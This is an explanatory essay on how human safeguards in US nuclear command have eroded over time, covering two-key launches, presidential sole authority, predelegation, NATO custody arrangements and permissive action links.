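# Why human-in-the-loop safeguards erode over time: the case of nuclear command procedures

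## What is a human-in-the-loop safeguard, and what does it mean for one to erode?

A human-in-the-loop safeguard is a step at which a person must check, approve or act before a system can go on. Hospitals, airlines and power stations all rely on such steps. So does American nuclear command, where officials have spent eight decades placing people between a warning and a decision, and between an order and a weapon. Some of these safeguards have eroded: over time they have lost the power to stop the failure that their designers meant them to stop. Erosion need not show. People may go on performing a step long after it could catch anything, and the step is then a formality. The nuclear case suits a study of how this happens, partly because so much depends on it and partly because the record is fairly open. The historian Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, notes that the United States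 has released more doctrine, testimony and declassified papers on the subject than any other nuclear power. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications: the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack and carry launch orders.)

### Two officers, two keys

The US Air Force has kept Minuteman intercontinental missiles in underground silos since the early 1960s. Two officers share a buried launch control centre and must turn their keys in unison to launch. In the Cold War control room described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the two switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both. Turning the keys counted as only one vote to launch. The missiles would launch when a second vote arrived from another crew or an airborne command post.

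The distance between the switches stops a single officer from launching alone, and the second vote stops two officers who have agreed to launch without an order. Before either safeguard applies, the crew checks the codes in the launch message against codes from a locked safe to guard against forgery. The Air Force also screens and monitors its crews. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the Air Force's own public affairs staff, explains that the screening looks for people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse a real one.

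The voting rule has the same double purpose. It lets several launch centres override one that tries to block an authorised launch. Knight-Boyle calculates in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that the missiles could still be launched if six of the ten officers refused, because five crews watch over each squadron of 50 missiles and two votes are enough. (Four refusals would leave only one vote if each came from a different crew, but an aircraft could then supply the other.) Nobody designed the key turn as a last appeal to conscience, and it serves poorly as one.

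### Always and never

According to the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), a nuclear weapon must always work when the president has authorised its use, and must never go off in any other circumstances. The political scientist Feaver (2017), testifying to senators in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, calls this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that helps with one half can hurt the other. For example, a president might give military commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, which is called predelegation. An enemy could then no longer prevent a nuclear response by killing the president, but more people could start a nuclear war, and some of them may be confused or cut off from reliable news. Extra locks and confirmations make unauthorized use less likely, but each is one more thing that can go wrong with a genuine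 order.

Sensors inside a warhead can keep it inert unless it goes through the spin and changes of altitude of a real delivery, with very little effect on whether it works when its use is ordered. Engineers can also design hardware to meet numerical safety limits. By the standards in the *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*, the chance that a weapon detonates before it receives its arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. Hardware protections still involve trade-offs. The explosive least likely to go off in a crash or fire is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, and some warheads have no room for it.

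People's reliability is measured too, at least on the "always" side. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, measures crew reliability as the probability that a crew receives a valid launch message and does everything needed to carry it out. A crew that stopped to doubt a valid order would lower that probability.

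Bombers allowed a human check after takeoff. The European Leadership Network (2025) quotes an Air Force chief of staff on the service's original "Fail Safe" concept, under which the alert force could take off but would not go on to its targets without a specific instruction. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight, as Knight-Boyle points out, so every human check on a missile has to come before launch.

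### From warning to launch

States broadly agree that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions but have yet to define which actions this covers, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The definition matters because people are involved at every stage of the American launch sequence, as publicly outlined, but do very different things at each.

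The process usually begins with a warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, and ground radars can confirm it roughly ten minutes into the flight. Operators want both because instruments that work on different physical principles are less likely to produce the same error. Officers at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, then report how confident they are that an attack is under way. This requires human judgement, and the official assessment includes the NORAD commander's own view of whether the sensor data are valid.

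If the threat looks serious, duty officers bring the president into a conference with whichever advisers they can reach. STRATCOM's commander sets out the strike options. The president then decides without needing anyone's consent, an arrangement called sole authority. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) put the briefing at as little as 30 seconds in some situations and the time for deliberation at six minutes or less. Blair, a former launch officer who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, also reported that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, key advisers were often not notified in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call.

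After the president decides, an officer in the Pentagon's war room authenticates the order by asking the president to read out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code confirms the president's identity, but it doesn't unlock any weapons or establish whether the order is wise or lawful. Staff in the war room then turn the order into a launch message of about 150 characters, which contains the war plan, the time to fire, the codes that unlock the missiles and the codes that authenticate the message.

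In the launch centres, the crews check the message against the codes in their safes, enter the plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys. Minuteman missiles could launch about two minutes after the message arrives; submarines need about 15 minutes. Knight-Boyle observes that the crews know almost nothing about why the order came, so they have no basis for judging it. In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, Kehler (2017), who led STRATCOM until 2013, defends this division of labour. He told senators that he and other senior leaders had the duty to settle legal doubts during the decision process, so that crews could trust the orders they received.

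Kehler and Blair differed on whether anyone between the president and the crews could refuse a launch order. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning, officers at the command centre would ask for an explanation, and that the law would oblige them to refuse an illegal order. Blair found such assurances unconvincing. He argued that the Pentagon normally sends the launch message straight to the crews and that STRATCOM receives it at the same moment, too late for a countermanding message to do much good. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kehler has in mind the conversation before the message goes out and Blair mostly the minutes after it. On either account, the chance to object all but ends when the war room transmits. Submarines may be a partial exception. Blair expected their crews to surface and confirm an order that came without any earlier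 rise in alert, and Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, mention a captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification in peacetime.

### Authority, possession and locks

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to use nuclear weapons from the ability to use them. An American president has the authority but cannot personally launch a weapon and relies on crews, who have most of the ability but no authority. Several of the safeguards in this history affect how far authority and ability are separated.

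Custody is physical possession of a weapon, with responsibility for who moves it and who gets near it. A military unit can have custody for years without any right to fire. The two-person rule divides the ability to act by requiring two qualified people to be present, and to agree, for any act involving nuclear weapons or their controls. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the Air Force's stated aim, which is that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The Pentagon's version requires each person to know the task well enough to detect a wrong action by the other, so having a second person present is not enough.

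A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. *Always/Never*, a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, which developed the device, traces it to the Kennedy administration, which wanted firmer assurance that nobody could use the weapons it shared with NATO allies unless the president agreed. A thief or a disobedient officer could have the weapon and still be unable to set it off. The code on the president's card identifies the speaker but does not unlock weapons.

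Launch under attack means firing missiles after an enemy attack is detected and before it lands. By Blair's figures, a missile from the far side of the planet takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine about 15. Missiles in silos cannot move out of the way, so a president who waits may lose them. The option keeps every human step in the sequence but removes most of the time the president has to exercise authority. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, described the result as "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch" before the first enemy warhead arrived.

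### Four ways to fail with age

Safeguards erode in four ways that are worth keeping apart, because an inspector would find something different in each case.

People may keep following a procedure after they forget the reason for it. In the Minuteman countdown, the commander calls out the characters of the message one at a time, and the deputy verifies and repeats them. A crew could turn this into a chant that looks perfect to an observer. The deputy would repeat what he hears without looking at his own copy, and no instructor would remember that the exercise exists to catch a misread letter.

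A new reason for a step may also replace the old one. The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike grew out of Truman's order in August 1945 that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. Its main justification later became the need to respond to a Soviet surprise attack within minutes. A step kept for a new reason may be useful but no longer do its original job, and people who have heard only the new reason have little cause to check.

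Someone may also disable a safeguard but leave it in place. Feaver describes a "paradox of control": the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to find work-arounds, which the commanders may not know about or fully understand. The lock is still on the weapon and the paperwork is in order, but the lock no longer slows anyone down. One example, whose history is disputed, is the Minuteman enable code, which readies a missile to accept its crew's launch command.

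Finally, people may skip the step. The conferences that no adviser joined come close to this, although no rule obliges a president to consult anyone. The *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), a standing Department of Defense directive, does set a rule for handling the weapons themselves. It forbids any departure from established procedure except in an emergency, which can include the sudden unavailability of people or equipment. A skipped step is probably the easiest of these failures to find afterwards, since it tends to leave a missing signature or an unanswered call.

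A real case can involve more than one of these. For example, a crew that has forgotten what a check is for has less reason to resist a proposal to bypass it.

### A test for erosion

For any safeguard, then, it helps to ask both which failure its designers meant it to catch and whether it would catch that failure today.

Asking what a step was designed to do avoids faulting it for failing to do something else. Two keys would not stop a president who mistook a false alarm for an attack, but that is a limit of the design, not erosion. The keys should still work against a lone officer as well as they ever did. The codes in the crews' safes are harder to judge. Crews take a match as proof that the president gave the order, but according to Blair, the war room and its alternate command centres hold every code that a launch message needs. A match therefore rules out a forger on the outside, but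 not someone in the war room acting without the president. That is enough if the designers wanted protection from outsiders, but if they wanted proof of the president's decision, the step falls short and may always have done so.

Years without a serious failure are weaker evidence that a safeguard would work today than they might seem. No American crew has ever received a genuine order to launch its missiles. Wellerstein complains that scholars dismiss questions about nuclear command because nothing has gone badly wrong so far, even though the assumptions and policies behind these systems have changed a good deal over the decades. Exercises, inspections, declassified reviews and near misses provide better evidence, though all of it is patchy. A safeguard is adequate if it would still make the failure it is meant to prevent much less likely, even if it cannot rule that failure out. The Department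 of Defense similarly defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance.

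## Why does the US president alone decide on nuclear use, and how did the reason change?

When the United States began planning to drop atomic bombs, no rule reserved the decision to the president. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had even promised not to use the bomb against a third country without each other's consent. Harry Truman learned that the bomb project existed only after he became president in April 1945. As Knight-Boyle recounts, the briefing paper that Truman read that month assumed that the army would use the bomb on Japan. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, wrote the paper and later described Truman's part in the bombings as "one of noninterference".

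### Taking the decision from the generals

The first argument over who should decide was about Kyoto. Henry Stimson, the civilian Secretary of War, demanded a veto over targets to keep the city off the list. General Leslie Groves replied that choosing targets was a military matter, as it usually had been. Stimson took the dispute to Truman and got his way. In *The President and the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2016) treats this dispute as the first time officials worked out whether the bomb was too political to leave to soldiers.

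Stimson's veto didn't put the president in charge. Groves drafted the strike order of 25 July, and Stimson and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. Truman gave no written approval. The order covered the first bomb and any later ones, which the air force was to drop "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so after Hiroshima the next bomb could be dropped without another decision from Washington.

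On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote back by hand that the army was not to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Atomic bombing, which until then would have continued unless somebody stopped it, now required Truman's approval.

Japan's offer to surrender that morning was reason enough to pause, but Truman gave his cabinet a second reason. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people "too horrible" and didn't like killing "all those kids". The Arms Control Association's *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'* reports that Truman had believed the targets were straightforward military installations, and that the civilian deaths shocked him. Knight-Boyle suspects that he also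 resented having been left out of the planning.

Congress reinforced the new arrangement with physical control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians, and gave it custody of the weapons. The president could direct the commission to transfer some to the armed forces. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history on the research website The President and the Bomb, points out that the act contained nothing about who could order a strike. But civilian custody kept the forces from using weapons the president hadn't released to them, at a time when bombs had no coded locks.

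The armed services repeatedly asked for custody of atomic weapons. The dispute peaked in July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. When James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, raised it on 15 July, Truman answered that he did not propose "to have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop a bomb. Six days later he told a larger meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it was used to "wipe out women and children and unarmed people". David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded that Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, then objected that 98% of the money for atomic energy went on weapons, which made no sense if the country wasn't going to use them. Lilienthal thought that if Truman had doubts about trusting the military with the bomb, Royall's objection could not have reassured him.

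Truman left the weapons with the commission. During his presidency he let the military have no more than nine complete weapons, which went to Guam starting in 1951.

### A rule for restraint, in a paper that wasn't

Royall had already asked in May 1948 for a formal ruling on who could authorise an atomic attack. He saw several possibilities, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff acting on their own initiative. He wanted the matter settled so that there would be "no delay in acting" if an enemy attacked suddenly. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it.

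NSC-30, a National Security Council paper from September 1948, gave the Chief Executive the decision to use atomic weapons in war, "when he considers such decision to be required". It appears to be the first formal statement of sole authority, which had already been the practice for three years.

NSC-30, which formalised the president's authority over nuclear use, suggests that the rule was not only about restraint. The paper called it "dangerously delusive" for the country to limit its own use of the bomb before there was international control. It said that the Soviets should never have the slightest reason to think the United States might hold back, and that the military must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly. It left the decision to the president partly so that nobody would have to make it in advance. Truman's wish to restrain use is clear from what he told Wallace, Forrestal and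 Lilienthal, but NSC-30 was meant to keep his options open.

Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs (Allen)*, warned that the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because people would not accept American casualties that a shorter war could avoid.

Truman had reserved the decision on nuclear use for the president to keep the generals from making it, and the Korean War gave presidents another reason to hold on to it, which was to avoid giving allies a say. In November 1950 Truman mentioned "active consideration" of atomic weapons at a press conference, and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. The Quebec Agreement was no longer binding, and Truman would offer only his "desire" to keep Attlee informed. A State Department paper of April 1951 stated that commitments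 to others should "in no way" limit the president's authority. Later presidents did sign consultation agreements, but with escape clauses. The NATO guidelines of 1962, for example, promised consultation "if time permits".

After the same press conference, the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise the bomb's use, but no such law existed. The President and the Bomb shows that the policy rested entirely on guidance and directives, and that officials only later began to appeal to the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

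### Speed first spread the authority around

In 1948 a fast nuclear response was hardly possible. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947. Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, planned on needing 40 to 45 days to go to war, and its commander said that a single bomber might need five days to take off. So saving minutes could not have been the reason for making the president the sole decider, whatever Royall hoped for if a sudden attack came.

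The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in 1953, and American planners began to worry that a surprise attack could destroy their forces on the ground. By 1957 Strategic Air Command had cut its preparation time to two hours. Civilian custody of the weapons no longer suited this readiness. Under *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), which Truman approved in his last months, the Pentagon was to hold the stocks abroad and as many weapons at home as it needed to be ready. Changes in weapon design also favored military custody. The Atomic Energy Commission had been able to keep a bomb's nuclear core, or pit, while the air force kept the rest. In the new sealed-pit weapons the core stayed inside, so whoever held the weapon also held the core. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90% of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons.

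Speed is now the usual argument for leaving the decision to one person, but in the 1950s it was an argument for letting several people decide, because the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to get an order from the president to the forces. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed a flock of enemy bombers about to attack, and asked whether he wouldn't use every weapon at hand.

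Eisenhower dealt with the problem by predelegation. In April 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He approved guidelines for wider permissions in May 1957 and the detailed instructions in late 1959. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), the instructions covered the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands, among others. They could use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked the United States or a major American force and the commanders had no time or no means to reach the president. The permission did not cover small clashes, and it ended as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor. The attack on American forces abroad did not have to be nuclear, so the commander in Europe could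 have used nuclear weapons if Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery.

Eisenhower was uneasy about this and kept tightening the wording. In June 1958 he objected that giving the power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In November 1959 he asked the deputy defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about what the instructions meant.

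In January 1961, ten days after the inauguration, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that if a commander faced a large Russian operation and couldn't reach the White House, he "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in force, and Johnson approved a similar version in March 1964.

Bundy summarised the rules for Johnson that September in a memorandum, which the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, later got declassified. Commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets high in the atmosphere or at sea, such as incoming bombers or a submarine about to fire. In other cases they had to "make every effort" to reach him first, as far as they could while preserving their command. If the Soviets attacked American forces abroad, a commander who couldn't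 reach the president could hit the attacking forces but not Soviet territory. If the Soviets attacked the United States itself, the head of Strategic Air Command was to strike the Soviet Union.

Voters did not know that presidents had predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, raised the subject during the 1964 campaign, and Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson let the denial stand. Even people writing top secret studies of the command system were not free to discuss the arrangement. The National Security Archive published the first documentary proof in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

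Predelegation came closer than anything else to quietly disabling the safeguard of sole authority. Oddly, presidents did this themselves, deliberately and with some care. Legally, the president was still the source of every permission. In practice, an officer cut off from Washington could have decided to use nuclear weapons, as Truman had feared a lieutenant colonel might, although this officer would have been a four-star commander with written conditions to meet.

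### The orders for a missing president

Planning for nuclear use was not always careful. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, describes standing orders, code-named Furtherance, for an attack in which the president died or disappeared. Commanders were to launch a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, or only one of the two countries had taken part.

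When planners drew up the first unified nuclear war plan in 1960, the commandant of the Marine Corps protested that it was unfair to strike China if China had done nothing. The next version let the president withhold attacks on particular countries. But the orders for a missing president apparently had no such provision to spare China, and Burr could not establish why it took until 1968 to add one. The vice presidency was vacant in March 1964. According to the notes of that month's briefing, the Secretary of Defense would take charge if there was neither a president nor a vice president, although by law the Speaker of the House came next.

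On 14 October 1968, Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders to commanders. The new orders would let commanders respond against one country and not the other, and make a limited response to a small or accidental attack. They would also require commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the new ones the next day.

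The last known permission, which lasted until 1992, allowed the commander of NORAD to use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether predelegation survived in some other form.

General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". That is probably right, but the benefits had also shrunk. Satellites, radars and better communications made it much more likely that a warning would reach the president in time for him to send back an order, so commanders had less need for advance permission.

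### One person and a few minutes

Missiles had meanwhile cut the time available from hours to half an hour or less. The solid-fueled Minuteman could launch almost at once. It was also a fixed target, and the military wanted the option of launching under attack. The documents in *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) cover the development of this capability from 1959 to 1979.

The equipment around the president came to reflect the same concern. Wherever the president travels, a military aide carries the "Football", a satchel of emergency and nuclear planning papers whose early arrangements are documented in Burr (2018). The war plans in it were originally bulky. Jimmy Carter complained that they were too complicated for a quick decision, and officials reduced them to a simpler set of options, which one of Clinton's military aides compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The simpler set makes it easier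 to choose an attack, but it's less clear that it helps anybody decide whether to attack at all. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and asked how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

Truman had wanted to make the bomb harder to use, but by this stage the case for sole authority was nearly the opposite. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has described the launch system as "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision. Wellerstein likewise says the command system as a whole is meant to enable the president's power rather than check it.

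### Did the new reason displace the old one?

In *The Button* (2020), William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina write that presidents first took control of the weapons so that nobody would use them again, and that speed had "nothing to do with" it. Wellerstein agrees that speed was not the original reason, but he puts more weight on the idea that only an elected civilian should make such a political decision. Knight-Boyle concludes that the rationale has changed drastically.

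Speed was a concern in 1948. Royall worried that May that confusion over who was in charge would cause delay, and NSC-30 called for forces that could act promptly. But the council could have prevented that delay just as well by choosing the Joint Chiefs, so speed doesn't explain why the choice was the president. Truman repeatedly gave a different reason.

Defenders of sole authority can accept all of this. Feaver, the political scientist, describes the history of nuclear command as "incremental, almost trial-and-error", with officials taking a measure, discovering unintended effects, and adjusting. If the system developed this way, the change of reason doesn't by itself discredit the rule, because a rule can prove useful for a purpose its author never intended. The usual defence today is that an enemy must believe the United States can respond before its forces are destroyed. Requiring two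 people to agree would add ways for that response to fail, since one of them might be dead or out of reach, or they might disagree. Wellerstein accepts that such a requirement could make the deterrent less credible.

In December 1962, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the decision to use nuclear weapons to belong to the American president, and that "history had given him this power." The National Security Archive reads this as criticism of presidential control. But the two men were discussing whether Europe should have its own nuclear force, so Kennedy may have meant only that there was no logical reason for the decision to belong to an American. Either way, he explained the power by history and didn't mention speed, even though he had just been through the crisis in which a quick decision might have mattered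 most. That would be strange if officials had by then consciously readopted the rule to allow a fast response.

The remark therefore lends a little support to the critics' account of the history. It doesn't show that sole authority is a bad rule, because an inherited arrangement can still be the best one available. Knight-Boyle, who describes the change of rationale at length, concludes that sole authority may be the best option as long as nuclear weapons exist.

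Truman wanted to prevent officers from using the bomb on their own judgement, and to prevent anyone from using it without absolute need. Leaving aside the decades of predelegation, sole authority still guards against the first danger, and coded locks have strengthened that protection. The safeguard against the second was Truman himself, a civilian who hated the idea of using the bomb and had days or weeks to think. The rule never required his successors to share his reluctance, and launch under attack takes away most of the time they would have to act on it. This part of the safeguard has eroded even though everyone followed procedure.

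The rule also covers more situations than the speed argument, which applies only when missiles are on their way. The argument has no obvious bearing on a first strike, because nothing then forces the president to decide within minutes. Kehler himself expects that officers would use the time to ask questions.

Even during an attack, how quickly the president must decide depends on how US nuclear forces are deployed. Perry and Collina argue that a response need not be immediate to deter, and would take the silo missiles off alert and end the option of launching on warning. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, partly agrees. He says launching on warning matters mostly in a surprise attack, because in a crisis the military would already have put bombers on alert and more submarines at sea, and the president would lose fewer options if the silo missiles were destroyed. But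 he opposes taking the missiles off alert because Minuteman guidance systems run continuously and often fail to restart after maintenance. He also argues that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert, with an advantage to whichever finished first.

### Who else could say yes?

Senior officials have reportedly tried twice, on their own initiative, to add a second person to the decision. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, is said to have told the military to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order from Nixon. Knight-Boyle accepts the story, relying on a *New York Times* obituary which reported that Schlesinger confirmed it years later. Wellerstein considers it unsubstantiated and doubts it. In a better documented case, around January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, advised officers in the nuclear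 chain of command to call him if an order came from Trump. The officers would not have had to comply with Schlesinger or Milley.

The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman argued in 2017 that a check is unreliable if it depends on the military disobeying orders without clear legal backing. They proposed requiring the Secretary of Defense to certify that a launch order is valid and the Attorney General to certify that it is legal, except while the country is under enemy attack. Representative Scott Peters's Nuclear First Strike Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would similarly require the Secretary of Defense to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike is valid and lawful. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025, would go further by requiring Congress to approve a first strike.

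These proposals don't restrict retaliation, so the objection that getting a second signature would use up scarce minutes mostly doesn't apply to them. It applies fully only to a rule requiring two people to approve every launch. Knight-Boyle's other objections are harder to dismiss. Somebody would have to decide, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, whether the country was already under attack, and a dispute about that could confuse the chain of command. The Markey-Lieu bill doesn't deal well with a president who wants to use nuclear weapons in a war that has already begun. A defence secretary might be a weak check, since the president chooses who holds the job. And if the secretary did refuse, an unelected official would have overruled the elected commander-in-chief.

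Knight-Boyle thinks such a veto would probably be unconstitutional, and Wellerstein also doubts that Congress could easily limit the president's power. The history weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because Truman and his advisers did not base sole authority on the Constitution. The Constitution also lets Congress make rules for the armed forces.

The policy has not changed. The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy reaffirmed that the president "remains the sole authority", although 61% of Americans said in a poll published in 2023 that they were uncomfortable with this. Both bills will lapse unless they are enacted before this Congress's term ends in January 2027. Knight-Boyle judged in 2025 that such legislation was unlikely to pass both houses even in the most favourable political conditions. A president could issue a directive requiring a second official to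 take part in the decision, much as Truman claimed the decision for himself, but the next president could cancel the requirement just as easily.

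## How did custody rules and launch locks become formalities?

Sole authority determines who may order a nuclear strike, but it cannot by itself stop someone who has a weapon from using it. Truman kept the weapons in civilian hands partly for that reason. Cremeans and Wainstein, in an official history of American strategic command, write that officials defended civilian custody rigidly at first and then relaxed it "with surprising speed" as the Soviet threat grew. Once the armed forces had the weapons, preventing unauthorized use depended more on the custody rules for weapons meant for allied forces in Europe and on the codes for missiles at home. The European rules were close to a formality by 1960, and the code on the Minuteman missile may have been one from the start.

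### Custody without possession

In December 1957 NATO's leaders agreed to store American nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. Until war came, the warheads would stay in American "custody", the word Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used in making the offer. According to the Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the Atomic Energy Act never used that word. The act's term was "possession", and section 92 barred foreign governments from possessing American atomic weapons.

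The change of word gave the military some room for interpretation. NATO's headquarters in Europe took "custody" to mean enough American control that nobody could get at a weapon without authorization except by force. It didn't specify how much force, so on a generous reading, a single guard with a rifle would meet the standard.

In 1958 Congress loosened the act so that the United States could share more with its allies. Defense officials assured Congress that they would keep the nuclear components apart from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. This safeguard was easy to understand, since an ally with a missile but no warhead doesn't possess a nuclear weapon. But bringing the two together took time, and the Pentagon wanted the Thor and Jupiter missiles it was supplying to European allies to be ready to fire quickly. It argued that removing a vital part and storing it elsewhere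 would delay the launch too much and might even make the system less safe.

The warheads therefore went onto the missiles. An American officer and an officer of the allied missile unit each held one launch key, and a launch required both. The Pentagon's historians wrote that American custody now "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, called this joint control. The Pentagon agreed that the missile system as a whole was under joint control, but it maintained that the American's power to prevent a launch "constitutes full possession of the weapon". That power did mean the allied officer couldn't fire the missile alone, but it is a weaker basis for claiming possession. The warhead was on an allied missile, and the American officer's key would have done little to stop anyone from taking the warhead away.

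In January 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, stretched the rule further when he decided to put allied strike forces on quick reaction alert, with complete nuclear weapons already loaded on allied planes and missiles. The procedures took effect that July. Nobody told the Joint Committee, although the law required the Defense Department to keep it fully and currently informed, so the committee had no chance to delay the alert. It could be effective when it had warning, and had held up a plan to supply allies with the Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket, until the money ran out in the summer of 1960.

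### What the committee found

The committee was already suspicious. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, its staff director, Ramey, wrote in 1960 that the committee had received no official word of the two-key arrangement until it asked. Meanwhile, officials seemed to be leaking favourable accounts to the press. Reporters toured a Thor base in England and published photographs of the two-key system, which the Defense Department still classified as secret. Ramey also wrote that "fictions" had developed between the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission about who was responsible for custody, and wondered whether the same was happening with the allies.

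In November and December 1960 a subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield visited 15 installations in 8 countries, from Britain to Turkey. It seriously doubted that the American custodians' "limited possession" satisfied the law, particularly where weapons sat on alert aircraft or missiles. It also found that the State and Defense Departments had built the system through secret agreements that Congress never saw. Holifield later recalled that the staff at one base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

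In September 1962, Holifield explained what he meant by fictional custody in a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) with General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He said the United States had "technical custody" but "very little real custody". In some but not all cases, allied forces effectively had the weapons, and Americans were present mainly to satisfy the act. Most members of Congress still believed that the executive branch was carrying out the law as they had written it.

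Holifield was not a neutral inspector, since he had been warning of an "erosion of civilian control" since before the tour. But the facts he relied on were not in dispute, because the Pentagon had itself described the alert procedures and argued that they were lawful. The Pentagon and the committee disagreed over whether an American guard or key holder amounted to possession. The committee had the better case, because officials had promised Congress in 1958 to keep the weapons separate from their carriers.

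The weapons were handed over through a series of changes, each of which saved some time for commanders who wanted to react faster. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* attributes this to a lack of written policy from the executive branch, which left the Defense Department and the services to go "their sometimes separate ways". In the terms of this history, officials had quietly disabled a safeguard but left its outward signs in place, with guards still at their posts and agreements that still provided for American custody.

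The committee did not demand that the alert stop, but it told the executive branch that if it wanted allies to share possession, it should ask Congress to change the law, with hearings and debate. Successive officials avoided asking. Senator Wallace Bennett, who had been on the tour, accepted that the law was hard to reconcile with conditions in the field, but he feared that local pressures would soften custody until there was "nothing much left but a paper".

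### A lock in place of a guard

During the tour Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested putting an electronic lock on the weapons, with Americans holding the master control. He was thinking of someone seizing the weapons, or of what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt" in an allied army. A lock, unlike a guard, would still protect a weapon after someone had taken it by force. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission was travelling with the group, and the weapons laboratories soon began work on the device, which became the permissive action link, or PAL. The committee's report recommended PALs for all the weapons in NATO Europe.

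National Security Archive notes, reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, describe a 1961 paper in which the Joint Chiefs found custody and control satisfactory and concluded that nothing had to change. John Pender, a State Department lawyer who read the paper that July, was troubled by the impression it gave that field units would use their weapons in a conflict "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president. A task force under General Earle Partridge then examined the same problem during the Berlin crisis and judged the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control. It wanted better protection against seizure for weapons assigned to allies, and thought permissive links would help.

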